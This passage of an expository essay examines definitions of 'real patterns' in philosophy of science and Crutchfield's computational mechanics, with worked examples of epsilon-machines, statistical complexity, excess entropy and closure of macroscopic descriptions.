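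Now suppose researchers have discovered only that A1 occurs twice. With A1 as an input, the program for D still has to contain A2 and A3, so it takes about 400 megabytes, a saving of 200. This is a real discovery about D, and the definition counts A1 as real. Finally, let Q be A1 followed by 200 megabytes of random digits unrelated to D. A program can keep the first half of Q, throw away the rest and continue as before, so Q also saves 200 megabytes.

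| String | Its complexity (MB) | Program for D, given the string (MB) | Saving (MB) | Real by conditions (i) and (ii)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | almost 0 | 600 | Yes |
| A1 | 200 | 400 | 200 | Yes |
| Q, or A1 with noise | 400 | 400 | 200 | Yes |

Q ought to fail, because A1 provides everything useful in Q at half the size. But A1 can't make Q redundant under condition (ii), because A1 doesn't produce all of D, and any string that produces all of D has a complexity of at least 600 megabytes. Padding a real pattern with noise therefore gives another real pattern, as long as the result is less complex than D. The temperature combined with the day of the week qualifies for the same reason.

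The restatement drops Ladyman and Ross's separate requirement of projectibility. Restoring it would not exclude Q, because Q supports every projection that A1 does. To exclude Q, Ladyman and Ross would have to require every part of a pattern to contribute to its projections.

### Conditional complexity as a repair

Suñé and Martínez reject fixing the definition by always preferring the simpler of two informative strings, because the strings may be informative about different things. The first half of A2 is simpler than A1, but it can't replace A1 because it concerns another part of D. Suñé and Martínez therefore need a way to express that one string already contains everything another contributes.

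They find it in conditional complexity. A pattern Q is dispensable for D if there is another pattern P such that

K(D|P,Q) = K(D|P) and K(P) < K(Q).

The equation means that once P is available, adding Q doesn't shorten the program for D. The inequality ensures that the simpler of the two patterns stays. A pattern is then real if it carries information about at least one dataset for which it is not dispensable.

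In the toy dataset, the program for D takes 400 megabytes when A1 is available, and adding Q does not reduce this. A1 is also simpler than Q, so Q is dispensable. When only the first half of A2 is available, the program takes 500 megabytes, and adding A1 cuts it to 300. Neither this half nor any other pattern simpler than A1 makes A1 dispensable, because nothing below 200 megabytes can hold everything A1 contributes.

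The new definition solves the problem of padding, but it has two consequences that Suñé and Martínez don't discuss. One is that every long stretch of A, such as A1, is real, however arbitrary its beginning and end. Someone who has A has no use for A1, but A can't displace it because A is more complex.

The other, more serious consequence is that the formula counts some random data as a real pattern. For example, the first half of a record of a million coin tosses shortens the program for the whole record by half a million bits, and nothing simpler can replace it. Suñé and Martínez can exclude this example only by reserving the word "pattern" for whatever makes a dataset compressible. Their formula doesn't enforce this restriction, because it counts the bits P saves but not the bits needed to describe P. Projectibility would exclude the coin tosses, because the first half of the record doesn't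 help predict the second. A satisfactory definition probably needs both the new test for redundancy and the old requirement of projectibility.

Suñé and Martínez raise a difficulty for every account of this kind. One can write any random string twice, call the result a dataset, and so make the string a real pattern. They reply that a dataset has to come from actual empirical research, but leave open what qualifies.

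### Where the Game of Life misleads

Scientists rarely have to rely on one dataset. Ladyman argues that they accept an object as real when it shows up in several independent kinds of data. He calls this triangulation. Poincaré accepted atoms after Jean Perrin and others had calculated their number by entirely different methods and got matching results. Geologists first proposed tectonic plates to explain large-scale rock and fossil evidence, and the idea won acceptance only when magnetic data from the ocean floor supported it. A random string that appears only in a dataset built to contain it has no independent support.

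Gliders appear only as cells on a grid, whereas temperature shows up in many settings besides the pressure of a gas. This is one of several reasons why Ladyman now warns against taking the Game of Life, Dennett's main example, as the model for real patterns in general.

The game also has a bottom level by design: the cells, which completely determine everything else. The cells don't push or pull one another, because the real mechanism is in the computer that updates them. A glider resembles an organism in keeping its form while its material changes, but an organism has to exploit physical and chemical processes to stay alive. In nature, wholes depend on how their parts interact. A protein works as it does because of its shape as well as its amino acid sequence, and an ecosystem exists only because its organisms affect one another.

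Another difference is that scientific patterns are lossy. A glider's position, direction and current shape determine its cells exactly, whereas the temperature, pressure and volume of a gas allow only approximate or probabilistic predictions of its behaviour. This raises a difficulty for Suñé and Martínez's starting principle that real patterns are those required for a lossless reconstruction of the data. A complete record of the molecules already determines the temperature, so it is hard to see why a reconstruction would require the temperature as well. Their formal definition does more to protect temperature's status as a real pattern, because under it only something simpler can make a pattern dispensable, and the record of the molecules is vastly more complex than the temperature.

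Ladyman also insists that real patterns concern what would happen as well as what did. He calls this modal structure, a term that covers causes, laws, probabilities and whatever else supports claims about unrealised cases. For example, Newton's law of gravitation implies that the Earth's orbit would be less stable without the Moon. No record of the actual solar system includes a moonless Earth, so a compressed version can't contain this information unless the compression also holds for cases outside the record. Ladyman holds that everything real is projectible in this way, and that an object can't be separated from the ways it would behave. Something that did not follow the exclusion principle, which stops two electrons from sharing a quantum state, would not be an electron.

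Such claims hold only within limits. In the usual model, a pendulum swings in the same way for ever, but a real pendulum's swing stays the same only roughly and for a while. When we generalise about systems on Earth, we always assume that no asteroid is about to hit the planet.

### One word for three jobs

The sharpest criticism in *Protecting rainforest realism* (Stanford, Humphreys and colleagues, 2010), a debate about the 2007 book, concerns the notion of structure. For Ladyman and Ross, structure replaces individual objects in fundamental physics, is what survives when one theory succeeds another, and explains why theories sometimes predict unexpected phenomena. Stanford doubts that any one kind of structure can do all three. Structure with fairly little content might survive every change of theory, but explaining successful predictions requires much more content.

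His example is the biologist J. F. Meckel, who believed that a developing embryo passes through the adult forms of simpler animals. Meckel concluded that human embryos must have gill slits at some stage, and observers later confirmed it. Biologists have since rejected his account of how embryos relate to evolutionary history, and modern theory doesn't preserve it even as an approximation. Meckel's theory therefore made a new and surprising prediction that was confirmed, even though the structure it described did not survive in later theories.

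Stanford also argues that modal structure doesn't explain such successes. He thinks that saying a theory describes what would happen in untested cases is just another way of saying that its predictions about those cases come true.

Ladyman and Ross answer that belief in modal structure affects research because it gives scientists a reason to recover old laws as special cases of new ones. Einstein did this when he kept the classical equation for gravity as a limit of general relativity. They deny that Meckel's conjecture, which concerns one particular historical process, describes a structure at all. In biology they would reserve the term "structure" for mathematical generalisations about what information living processes can transmit. They believe they can meet the general challenge about a single notion of structure, but say they lack the space to do so.

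Ladyman and Ross gave their other critics even less of an answer. Humphreys accused them of evasion for refusing to say what makes a structure physical and not merely mathematical, and they replied that they don't know. Hawley could not tell whether individual things are real patterns or only book-keeping devices for tracking them, since the book describes them both ways. Ladyman and Ross conceded that their account of structure was incomplete but did not answer her question.

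Ladyman and Ross are confident that biology and the other special sciences track real patterns because those sciences sometimes make surprising predictions that succeed. The reply about Meckel creates a problem for this argument, because if his prediction succeeded without describing any structure, such successes are weaker evidence than Ladyman and Ross need.

Their own definition suggests a better answer, though they don't give it. Meckel's theory contained the more modest regularity that the embryos of higher animals resemble those of lower animals at corresponding stages. This pattern is projectible to species nobody has examined, and biologists kept it when they abandoned the structure Meckel had proposed to account for it and began to explain it by common descent. This answer requires giving up the claim that theories preserve structure whenever they make successful new predictions,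 but rainforest realism doesn't need that claim as long as the patterns last.

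## Crutchfield: the smallest model that predicts as well as possible

Dennett, Ladyman and Ross all test patterns that somebody has already proposed. Jones and Brown already have their rules when they look at the dots, and physicists used temperature long before anyone asked whether science could do without it. Crutchfield wanted a method that would find the pattern in a record even if nobody knew what kind of pattern to look for.

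Crutchfield came to this from the study of chaos, in which simple deterministic rules produce behaviour that looks random. By the 1970s many physicists suspected that turbulence in fluids was chaotic in this sense. *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (Crutchfield 2017) describes how they tested the idea. In 1980 and 1981 they worked out how to reconstruct the changing state of a whole flow from a series of measurements at a single point. By 1987 they could also extract equations of motion from such a series, but only if they had chosen a suitable family of functions for the equations. If they chose badly, the method failed without indicating which family to try next.

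In *Inferring Statistical Complexity* (1989), Crutchfield and Karl Young stopped choosing the family in advance and used the record itself to define the states of the model. This was the start of computational mechanics. ("Computational" refers to how a process stores and transforms information, not to the use of computers.)

### Pasts that predict the same future

Take a process that produces one symbol at each step, say a 0 or a 1. At any moment, the symbols so far are its past and the symbols still to come are its future. Two pasts x and x′ are equivalent if they give every possible future the same probability:

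x ~ x′ if and only if Pr(future | x) = Pr(future | x′)

A causal state is a complete set of equivalent pasts. For example, in a sequence that alternates between 0 and 1, all the pasts that end in 0 form one causal state and all the pasts that end in 1 form another, because the last symbol is enough to predict everything that follows.

Causal states are a coarse-graining of pasts, and they must predict the entire future of the same sequence. A prediction has to give the right probabilities, not just a good guess. *Between order and chaos* (Crutchfield, 2011) illustrates this with a fair coin. No strategy is right more often than always guessing heads, but that guess leaves out the fact that tails are equally common.

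The current causal state and the next symbol together determine the next causal state. Two pasts in the same state give the same probabilities for all futures, including those that begin with a 1, so if a 1 follows both pasts, they still give the same probabilities for everything after it. One can therefore draw the causal states as circles connected by arrows, each labelled with a symbol and its probability. This diagram is the epsilon-machine. To use it, an observer reads the probabilities of the next symbol from the arrows leaving the current state, then follows the arrow for the symbol that appears.

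In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield use "causal" in what they call the weakest sense available, a probabilistic version of Hume's idea that a cause is something its effect regularly follows. An epsilon-machine gives the probabilities of sequences nobody has seen yet, but those probabilities might not hold if somebody interfered with the process. What Ladyman means by modal structure includes what would happen in that case.

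### Memory, randomness and excess entropy

The statistical complexity Cμ is the entropy of the distribution over causal states:

Cμ = −Σ Pr(s) log₂ Pr(s)

The sum runs over the causal states s, and Pr(s) is the share of time the process spends in state s. Cμ is the average amount of information about the past, in bits, that someone has to keep to predict as well as possible.

The entropy rate hμ is the uncertainty about each new symbol that remains even for an observer who knows the causal state:

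hμ = −Σ Pr(s) Σ Pr(x|s) log₂ Pr(x|s)

The inner sum runs over the possible next symbols x. One can also define hμ without the machine, as the limit of the entropy of a block of symbols divided by its length, as the block grows longer.

The excess entropy **E** is the mutual information between the whole past and the whole future:

**E** = I(past; future)

**E** can't exceed Cμ, because the causal state contains all the information in the past that helps predict the future. The two are equal only if the state the process was in can always be worked out from the symbols that follow. Otherwise an observer has to remember distinctions between states that later symbols don't always reveal.

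A fair coin and an all-heads sequence both have a statistical complexity of zero. Every past of the coin gives the same prediction, so there is only one causal state, with probability 1, and log₂ 1 is 0. The all-heads sequence has only one past, so it too has one causal state. The coin has an entropy rate of one bit per toss and the all-heads sequence has a rate of zero, but neither requires any memory to predict as well as possible. An alternating sequence has two equally likely causal states and needs one bit of memory to track which symbol comes next.

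This conflicts with Dennett's test. A frame of 900 black dots is far shorter to describe than its bit map, and so is a long record of a coin that lands heads only 10% of the time, so both contain real patterns by his standard. For Shalizi and Crutchfield, a set of states captures a pattern only if, for some number of symbols L,

H(next L symbols | state) < L × H(one symbol)

In words, knowing the state has to make a block of symbols more predictable than the same number of independent draws. The black frame and the biased coin both fail because, once the overall frequencies are known, earlier symbols don't help predict later ones. Crutchfield counts only dependence between parts of a sequence, so his usage is narrower than the ordinary one, in which a constant sequence is about as regular as anything could be.

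### The golden mean process

The golden mean process generates binary sequences in which no two 0s are adjacent. There are 2 permitted sequences of length one, 3 of length two, then 5, 8 and 13. These are Fibonacci numbers, and the ratio of each to the one before approaches the golden mean, about 1.618. In the standard version, 0 and 1 are equally likely whenever both are allowed.

After a 1, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. After a 0, it has to be 1. Nothing earlier makes a difference, so there are two causal states, A for pasts that end in 1 and B for pasts that end in 0. The process enters B only from A, and does so half the time, so it spends half as long in B as in A. The shares are therefore 2/3 and 1/3, which give

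Cμ = −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.918 bits

The next symbol carries one bit of uncertainty in A and none in B, so

hμ = (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 0 ≈ 0.667 bits per symbol

To find **E**, suppose an observer sees only the future and tries to work out which state the process was in. If the next symbol is 0, the state was A. If it is 1, which happens two-thirds of the time, A and B are equally likely. Later symbols don't help, because a 1 leads to A from either state. On average the observer is left with 2/3 of a bit of uncertainty about the state, so the past and the future share only the rest:

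**E** = 0.918 − 0.667 ≈ 0.252 bits

Shalizi and Crutchfield give a formula for processes whose causal states correspond one to one with blocks of the last R symbols: Cμ = **E** + R·hμ. Here R is 1.

### The even process

In the even process, 1s come in runs of even length, with 0s between them. The process is in state A after an even number of 1s since the last 0 (including none), and in state B after an odd number. In A, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In B, the next symbol has to be 1, to complete the pair.

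The process again enters B only from A, and does so half the time it is in A. The shares of 2/3 and 1/3, the statistical complexity of 0.918 bits and the entropy rate of 0.667 are therefore the same as before. The proportion of 0s is also the same, one in three. But the excess entropy is much higher, because an observer who sees only the future can always eventually work out which state the process was in by counting the 1s before the first 0. If the count is odd, the process was in B, and if it is even, the process was in A. **E** therefore equals Cμ, or 0.918 bits.

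In both processes, knowing the state reduces the uncertainty about the next symbol from 0.918 bits to 0.667. For the golden mean process, that is the whole benefit, because the effect of the old state is gone after one step. In the even process, knowing the state continues to improve prediction until the next 0.

The two processes also differ in how far back an observer has to look. The last symbol is enough for the golden mean process, but no fixed number of symbols is always enough for the even process. An observer who sees only the last ten symbols can work out the state if they include a 0, by counting the 1s since the last 0. If all ten are 1s, which happens one time in 32, the observer can't tell whether the run has been odd or even, and the odds are the same as if the observer had seen nothing. A table of predictions for every permitted block of ten symbols would have 232 rows and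 still fail in this case, while the epsilon-machine always predicts correctly with two states.

| Process | Causal states | Cμ (bits) | hμ (bits per symbol) | **E** (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternating | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Golden mean | 2 | 0.918 | 0.667 | 0.252 |
| Even | 2 | 0.918 | 0.667 | 0.918 |

The table counts only recurrent states, the ones the process keeps returning to. An observer of the alternating sequence doesn't know in advance what the first symbol will be, and Crutchfield represents this ignorance with an extra, transient state. The first symbol provides one bit, and every later prediction is certain. Someone who starts watching the even process in the middle of a run of 1s may have to wait much longer, until the first 0 appears, to learn which state the process is in.

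### Why no other summary does better

Shalizi and Crutchfield compare the causal states with every other way of grouping pasts. They prove that no other grouping predicts better, and that any grouping that predicts equally well needs at least as much memory. If it needs exactly as much, they prove it is the same grouping with different labels.

A causal state predicts the future as well as the whole past does, because by definition it gives the same probabilities for the future as each past in it. No summary of the past can do better, since it can't contain more information about the future than the whole past does.

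The proof of minimality relies on the fact that mixing different predictions always increases the average uncertainty. In the golden mean process, someone who forgot the last symbol would mix A with B and expect a 1 two-thirds of the time. Their uncertainty would be 0.918 bits, compared with 0.667 for someone who kept the states apart. A summary that predicts as well as possible must therefore keep all the causal states apart, though it may also divide them further. For example, one could remember the last two symbols of the golden mean process. The possible pairs are 11, 01 and 10, each with probability 1/3, so remembering which one occurred takes 1.585 bits. Since 11 and 01 lead to the same predictions, 0.667 of those bits don't improve the predictions.

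Uniqueness follows from the same argument. If a summary that predicts equally well only divides causal states, then its current group determines the causal state. If it also takes no more memory, it can't have divided any of them, so the two groupings match, except possibly on sets of pasts with probability zero.

These results partly answer the complaint that a pattern is whatever description someone prefers. The sequence and the goal of predicting all of its future together determine the best summary. Under Dennett's test, Jones and Brown see two equally real patterns in the same dots, but at most one of them can have identified the causal states.

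### The price of perfect prediction

The theorems' most important assumptions are that the process is stationary, meaning that its probabilities stay the same over time, and that somebody knows the exact probability of every sequence of every length. The process must also produce discrete symbols at discrete time steps and have no spatial extent. Shalizi and Crutchfield expect harder mathematics to remove most of these restrictions, but they see no clear way to drop stationarity and still get substantial results.

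They also assume that predictions use only the process's own past, and they defend this as an advantage. Somebody who has one copy of a document can predict a second copy perfectly, even if the document is gibberish, so we learn nothing about the pattern in the text from that success.

Which model is smallest also depends on the goal of predicting the entire future. For predicting only the next few symbols, a simpler set of states may do just as well, because two pasts can give the same predictions for the near future but different ones for later.

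A more awkward consequence is that the statistical complexity doesn't reflect how much the memory improves prediction. For example, a coin that repeats its last result 51% of the time (the example is not from the literature on epsilon-machines) has two equally likely causal states, so Cμ is one bit. But remembering that bit reduces the uncertainty about the future by only about 0.0003 bits, and Dennett would happily ignore such a small bias. If the chance of repeating falls to exactly 50%, the two states merge and Cμ drops to zero. A large Cμ therefore doesn't guarantee a strong pattern, and one should always read it together with **E**.

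Shalizi and Crutchfield suggest how to restore Dennett's trade-off between accuracy and effort. Each level of accuracy should have a smallest machine, and these machines should form a series from a one-state machine that stores nothing about the past up to the epsilon-machine. Jones's rule and Brown's could both belong to such a series. Shalizi and Crutchfield left its general shape as an open question, and Crutchfield lists later work on the problem under the name causal rate distortion theory.

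The epsilon-machine is the smallest model for predicting a process, but a smaller model can sometimes produce it. *The Calculi of Emergence* (Crutchfield, 1994) analyses a source with two hidden states, which is equally likely to stay in its current state or switch at every step. It emits a 0 when it moves from the second state to the first, and a 1 otherwise. Running the source takes one bit of memory, because the two states are equally likely. An observer who sees only the symbols has to infer the hidden state from the number of 1s since the last 0. The chance that a 0 comes next is 0 straight after a 0, 1/4 after one 1, 1/3 after two, 3/8 after three, and so on, approaching 1/2. Each count gives a different prediction, so the epsilon-machine has infinitely many states. Its statistical complexity is about 2.71 bits.

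This is consistent with the theorems, because the hidden states are not a summary of the observed past. But it means that the epsilon-machine may not describe the mechanism. A realist would be wrong to say that the causal states are what this source is "really" made of.

### Estimating a machine from a finite record

In practice, researchers don't know the exact probabilities and have to estimate them from data. One family of methods does this by splitting states. The best-known example is Causal-State Splitting Reconstruction (CSSR), which Shalizi and colleagues developed. It starts with a single state, as if the symbols were independent. It then compares how often each symbol follows longer and longer pasts, and creates a new state whenever a statistical test finds a clear difference. Finally, it splits states further until each combination of state and symbol leads to only one next state.

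The test has to be strict enough to ignore chance differences. In a thousand tosses of a fair coin, heads might follow heads 52% of the time and follow tails only 48% of the time. Splitting states over any difference would wrongly imply that each toss depends on the one before, but requiring too large a difference would merge states that really are distinct. The analyst sets this threshold and the maximum length of the pasts to consider.

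More data help, but they still can't settle some questions. In the even process, a block of forty 1s has a probability of about one in a million, so a record of a million symbols would contain about one such block on average. An analyst could hardly use that record to distinguish the even process from one that breaks the rule after forty 1s. With Crutchfield's hidden source, the analyst would need thousands of examples to tell a 3/8 chance of a 0 from the 2/5 chance after one more 1.

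If longer pasts keep producing new states, the model may need a different kind of memory. Shalizi's online notebook *Computational Mechanics* recommends starting with the least powerful class of machines that works and moving to the next class if the machines keep growing. Crutchfield replaces the hidden source's infinite list of states with a single state and a counter for the 1s since the last 0. This improves our understanding of the source, but with a finite record it can be hard to tell whether the number of states is growing because of the process or noise.

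When Shalizi and Crutchfield proved their theorems, they could say that existing methods would find the right machine given unlimited data, but they had no full theory of the errors to expect from limited data. Critics later attacked the inference methods in the early papers. Crutchfield replied that many of their objections confused different kinds of state, and that newer techniques had made almost all of the objections moot. One of these techniques, Bayesian structural inference, compares candidate machines by how well they account for the data. It represents the uncertainty more accurately, but someone has to supply the candidates. Only the definition of causal states, therefore, fully meets the aim of not choosing a model class in advance.

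Crutchfield nevertheless reports that he and his colleagues used the approach successfully to work out how layers of atoms stack in disordered crystals from the way the crystals scatter X-rays. They applied it to two published measurements of zinc sulphide and compared their results with those of an older model, which described the disorder as faults in a regular crystal. Their solution covers only one type of disorder, in closely packed layers.

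### Spin chains

Physicists sometimes already know the probabilities, so they don't have to estimate them. Aguilar (2026), in *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?*, uses chains of spins, which are tiny magnets that point up or down. The energy of a chain depends on how neighbouring spins line up and on any external magnetic field, and a standard formula gives the probability of each arrangement from its energy and the temperature. Aguilar then reads the chain from left to right, treating the spins to the left of a point as the "past" and the spins to the right as the "future".

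Physicists usually describe magnets by their magnetisation, but very different chains of spins can have the same magnetisation. It is zero if the spins are independent and equally likely to point either way, and also if they strictly alternate. These two chains have different epsilon-machines, with hμ = 1 and Cμ = 0 for the independent spins, and hμ = 0 and Cμ = 1 for the alternating ones.

One of Aguilar's chains has a weak interaction between immediate neighbours and a stronger one that makes second neighbours point in opposite directions. Its typical arrangements repeat up, up, down, down. Aguilar finds an entropy rate of about 0.42, an excess entropy of about 1.17 bits and a statistical complexity of about 2 bits. These fit the formula Cμ = **E** + R·hμ, with R = 2 because the interactions reach second neighbours. Aguilar takes the 2 bits as a sign of period four, since log₂ 4 is 2. But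 a nearly random chain with very faint interactions of the same range would also have a Cμ of about 2 bits, because its four causal states would be almost equally likely. The excess entropy is better evidence of order, because it would be close to zero in the nearly random chain.

When each spin interacts with its three nearest neighbours on either side, there are at most eight recurrent causal states, one for each arrangement of the last three spins. One of Aguilar's machines has all eight, plus seven transient states. Three spins are enough for an observer to identify the state, although Aguilar concludes that it takes seven. Of the transient states, one represents an observer who has seen no spins, two represent an observer who has seen one, and four represent an observer who has seen two.

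Aguilar finds that the machines agree with the most probable arrangements of the spins. This is a useful check on the calculations, but the machines and the arrangements both come from the same known probabilities, so it doesn't test whether anyone could discover the pattern from measurements.

### Patterns that the system itself uses

An epsilon-machine still describes a process for an outside observer. In *The Calculi of Emergence*, Crutchfield tries to move the observer inside the system.

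Crutchfield begins with what physicists call pattern formation, such as the rolling currents in a heated fluid or the spiral waves in certain chemical mixtures. Scientists usually recognise these patterns with concepts they already have, so the patterns are "guessed and then verified". Sometimes scientists miss them. Researchers at first denied that there were patterns in the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, now a standard example of a chemical system that organises itself, even though the patterns were already there. He compares an observer who relies on existing concepts to someone who reads messages with a fixed codebook and takes anything outside it to be noise.

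In intrinsic emergence, by contrast, some part of the system makes use of the pattern. His example is an efficient market. Traders' decisions together produce prices, and the traders then rely on those prices to decide what to buy, sell or produce. The prices affect how the market works even if no economist studies it. The observer is now a part of the system that can process enough information to take advantage of the pattern.

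This observer needn't have a theory of the market, because Crutchfield counts any behaviour adapted to regularities in the surroundings as a "model". A scientist may have to infer the model from what the trader does. In general, Crutchfield pictures a world of agents in which each agent's environment consists of the others. Each agent senses only part of that environment and has limited resources for predicting the rest.

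The same idea separates two cases of gliders in the Game of Life, although Crutchfield doesn't discuss them. A lone glider on an empty grid is a pattern for whoever watches the screen. Only the streams of gliders in the chess-playing computer look like intrinsic emergence, because they carry signals between its parts and it would stop working without them.

Crutchfield thinks this makes novelty and pattern less dependent on an outsider, because the test is now whether the system gains some ability from the pattern. He doesn't claim to remove the outsider altogether, and in the paper's abstract he calls detecting emergence "inherently subjective". Somebody still has to decide which part of a market counts as a trader and what would count as using a price. But those choices can be checked to some extent. If traders who receive false prices make the same decisions as before, they weren't using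 the prices, even if an economist finds the prices useful.

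## When a coarse description can do without the details

Crutchfield's method builds an epsilon-machine for any series of measurements, useful or not. Someone could record the temperature of a gas every second, or whether the number of molecules in the left half of its container is odd or even. Both series have causal states, so it takes a separate argument to show that only the temperature is worth recording.

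### Refining the measurements

In Shalizi and Moore's procedure, an observer starts with the quantities they can measure and want to predict, and checks whether the current values predict the future as well as the whole record does. Often they don't. If a particle moves at constant velocity, its last two positions determine the next one, but its present position alone doesn't. Once the observer keeps the earlier position or adds velocity as a second variable, the current values are enough. The process is then Markov, meaning that the present state makes the past irrelevant to prediction. Shalizi and Moore propose that good macrostates are the ones at which this refinement stops. For any starting set of measurements, there is a unique coarsest refinement that is Markov, and its macrostates are their own causal states.

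Physicists have long replaced a system's history with a description of its present state, without using computational mechanics. For example, a ferromagnet's response to a magnetic field depends on the fields it has been in before. One can predict the response from that history, or from the current field and magnetisation.

Sometimes the observer has to merge values instead. In some liquid crystals, rod-shaped molecules line up, and the two ends of a rod are interchangeable. An instrument that treated one end as the front would report one of two opposite directions at random, and merging the two directions would lose no predictive power. The time between measurements matters too. If someone measures the pressure and internal energy of a litre of gas once a year, the molecules mix so thoroughly between measurements that no reading helps predict the next, so all the readings belong to a single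 causal state.

The procedure also explains how thermodynamics and hydrodynamics can both correctly describe the same fluid, because observers who start from different measurements can end up with different macrostates. An observer who wants to predict local densities needs to know the local densities, but totals may be enough for an observer who only wants to predict totals.

### Predictive efficiency

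When several levels of description can each be used to predict their own future, they can still be compared by how efficiently they do so. Shalizi and Moore use a measure from Jay Palmer called predictive efficiency, which is the excess entropy divided by the statistical complexity, **E**/Cμ. It is the share of the remembered information that bears on the future. The even process scores 1 and the golden mean process only 0.27, although both need the same amount of memory.

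Shalizi and Moore apply the measure to a cubic centimetre of argon whose temperature, pressure and number of atoms are fixed, so that only the internal energy fluctuates. Specifying the energy takes 33.3 bits. Over a millisecond, 4.4 bits of uncertainty build up, so 28.9 of the 33.3 bits are predictive, an efficiency of 0.87. Specifying the microstate takes 6.6 × 10^20 bits, and about half of them help predict the microstate a nanosecond later, an efficiency of 0.5.

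They call a set of variables emergent if it is a coarse-graining of another set and has a higher predictive efficiency than that set. By this definition, thermodynamics emerges from the motion of the atoms. The two figures for argon use different time steps, which makes the microstate's efficiency higher relative to the energy's than it would be if the steps were the same. The energy's efficiency would be almost 1 at nanosecond steps, and the microstate's would be almost 0 at millisecond steps. Coarse-graining can also lower the efficiency, which Crutchfield calls submergence.

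This comparison measures how well the energy predicts its own future and how well the atoms predict theirs, but it leaves out whether knowing the atoms would improve predictions of the energy.

### Three states and two

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, ask that question directly. They compare a detailed process X with a macroscopic process Z that someone computes from it. Z has informational closure if its own past carries as much information about its future as the whole past of X does:

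I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

The equation has to hold however far into the future one looks.

For example, take a system with three detailed states, a1, a2 and b. The first two make up the macro-state A, and b alone makes up B. At each step the system moves with these probabilities (the numbers are not from the paper, which treats the three-state case in general):

| From | To a1 | To a2 | To b |
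|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| a2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| b | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The system leaves A with probability 0.3, whether it is in a1 or a2, and leaves B with probability 0.4. Someone who sees only A and B can therefore predict the next letter as well as someone who sees all three states, and both have about 0.920 bits of uncertainty per step. The two-state description loses no information about future letters, but it can no longer be used to predict whether the system will be in a1 or a2.

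Other groupings fail because they discard details that would improve the prediction. Merging a2 with b, for example, would combine a state that has a 0.1 chance of moving to a1 with one that has a 0.2 chance. A badly chosen summary can be harder to model than the system itself. Rosas and colleagues describe a three-state process that has two causal states, while a two-valued summary of it has infinitely many.

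Closure and efficiency can disagree, as the same example shows. The system spends 2/7 of its time in a1, 2/7 in a2 and 3/7 in b, which gives these values:

| | Three states | Two states |
|---|---|---|
| Cμ (bits) | 1.557 | 0.985 |
| hμ (bits per step) | 1.328 | 0.920 |
| **E** (bits) | 0.229 | 0.066 |
| Predictive efficiency | 0.15 | 0.07 |

The two-state description is closed but has less than half the efficiency of the detailed one. Much of what was predictable about the system was its tendency to stay in a1 or a2, which the grouping discards. By Shalizi and Moore's definition this is submergence, although nobody could predict A and B better than the two-state description allows.

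### Two machines and three closures

Rosas and colleagues define two further kinds of closure by comparing machines. The epsilon-machine of Z groups the pasts of Z that give the same probabilities for Z's future. Their upsilon-machine groups the pasts of X that give the same probabilities for Z's future, so it keeps exactly the microscopic distinctions that matter for predicting Z.

Z is causally closed if the states of these two machines correspond one to one. They do in the example, where the upsilon-machine puts all pasts ending in a1 or a2 into one state and all pasts ending in b into another, and these two states match A and B.

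Computational closure holds if one can get the causal states of Z's epsilon-machine by merging causal states of X's. Here X has three causal states, and merging a1 with a2 gives the two states of Z. When closure holds, coarse-graining the data and then building the machine gives the same result as building the detailed machine and then coarse-graining it.

The paper's first theorem states that informational and causal closure are equivalent. Causal closure implies informational closure because, if the two machines match, they carry the same information about Z's future. The converse relies on minimality. The upsilon-machine is the coarsest grouping of X's pasts that predicts Z as well as possible. If Z's own past predicts equally well, Z's causal states can differ from the upsilon-machine's states only by dividing some of them further. But Z's causal states are also the coarsest grouping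 of Z's pasts that predicts this well, so they don't divide any, and the two machines match.

By the second theorem, causal closure implies computational closure if Z's value depends only on X's current state. Two pasts that give the same probabilities for X's future must also give the same probabilities for Z's, because Z is computed from X. Each state of the upsilon-machine therefore merges one or more causal states of X, and under causal closure these merged states are also Z's causal states.

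The restriction to the current state is necessary. Suppose X is a series of fair coin tosses and Z is the number of tosses since the last head. The current value of Z predicts its future as well as the full record of tosses does, so Z has informational closure. But predicting Z takes memory, whereas the coin has a single causal state, and nobody can get several states by merging one. (Rosas and colleagues use a different example, a copy of X that lags one step behind. It doesn't work if X is at all random, because anyone with the original already knows the copy's next value.)

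Computational closure does not imply the other two. The paper's counterexample is a four-state process that works like a device displaying one coin toss while the next has already landed inside it. Someone who sees only the display sees a fair coin, which has one causal state. Merging all the process's states always gives a single state, so the display is computationally closed. But someone who could look inside would predict the next toss with certainty, whereas the display's past gives no information about it, so the display falls one bit short of informational closure.

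This example also shows why Rosas and colleagues consider informational closure more robust. The display behaves like a fair coin only if the hidden toss starts out random. If somebody sets the hidden coin to heads, the fair-coin model is wrong about the next toss. In the three-state example, the chance of leaving A is 0.3 whether the system starts in a1, a2 or any mixture of them. Mathematicians who study Markov processes call this kind of grouping strongly lumpable. Rosas and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, existing algorithms for finding such groupings can find closed levels when applied to the causal states of X. In a large system, the main difficulty is estimating those causal states.

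### Software, gases and memories

Rosas and colleagues compare causally closed processes to software. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the new value of c depends on the values of a and b, not on the spins of the electrons in the computer's transistors, so a programmer can control c by setting a and b. Similarly, someone who wants to steer a closed process only has to set its macro-variables, because adjusting the details would give them no more control.

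Quanta Magazine's description of such levels as operating independently of the details below is right about prediction, but those details still determine which macroscopic processes a system can run. Rosas and colleagues therefore don't claim that any software can run on any substrate. They also say that an upsilon-machine supports causal claims about interventions only if X includes everything relevant. If X leaves something out, the machine is the best available guess about the causes.

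Their simplest physical case is the Ehrenfest model of a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, the model picks one of n molecules at random and moves it to the other chamber with probability q. If z molecules are in the first chamber, their number falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. Only z appears in these formulas, so the count has informational closure and therefore the other two kinds as well. With 40 molecules, there are more than a trillion detailed states but only 41 possible counts. The result depends on the molecules being interchangeable. If some moved more readily than others, it would matter which ones were in the first chamber.

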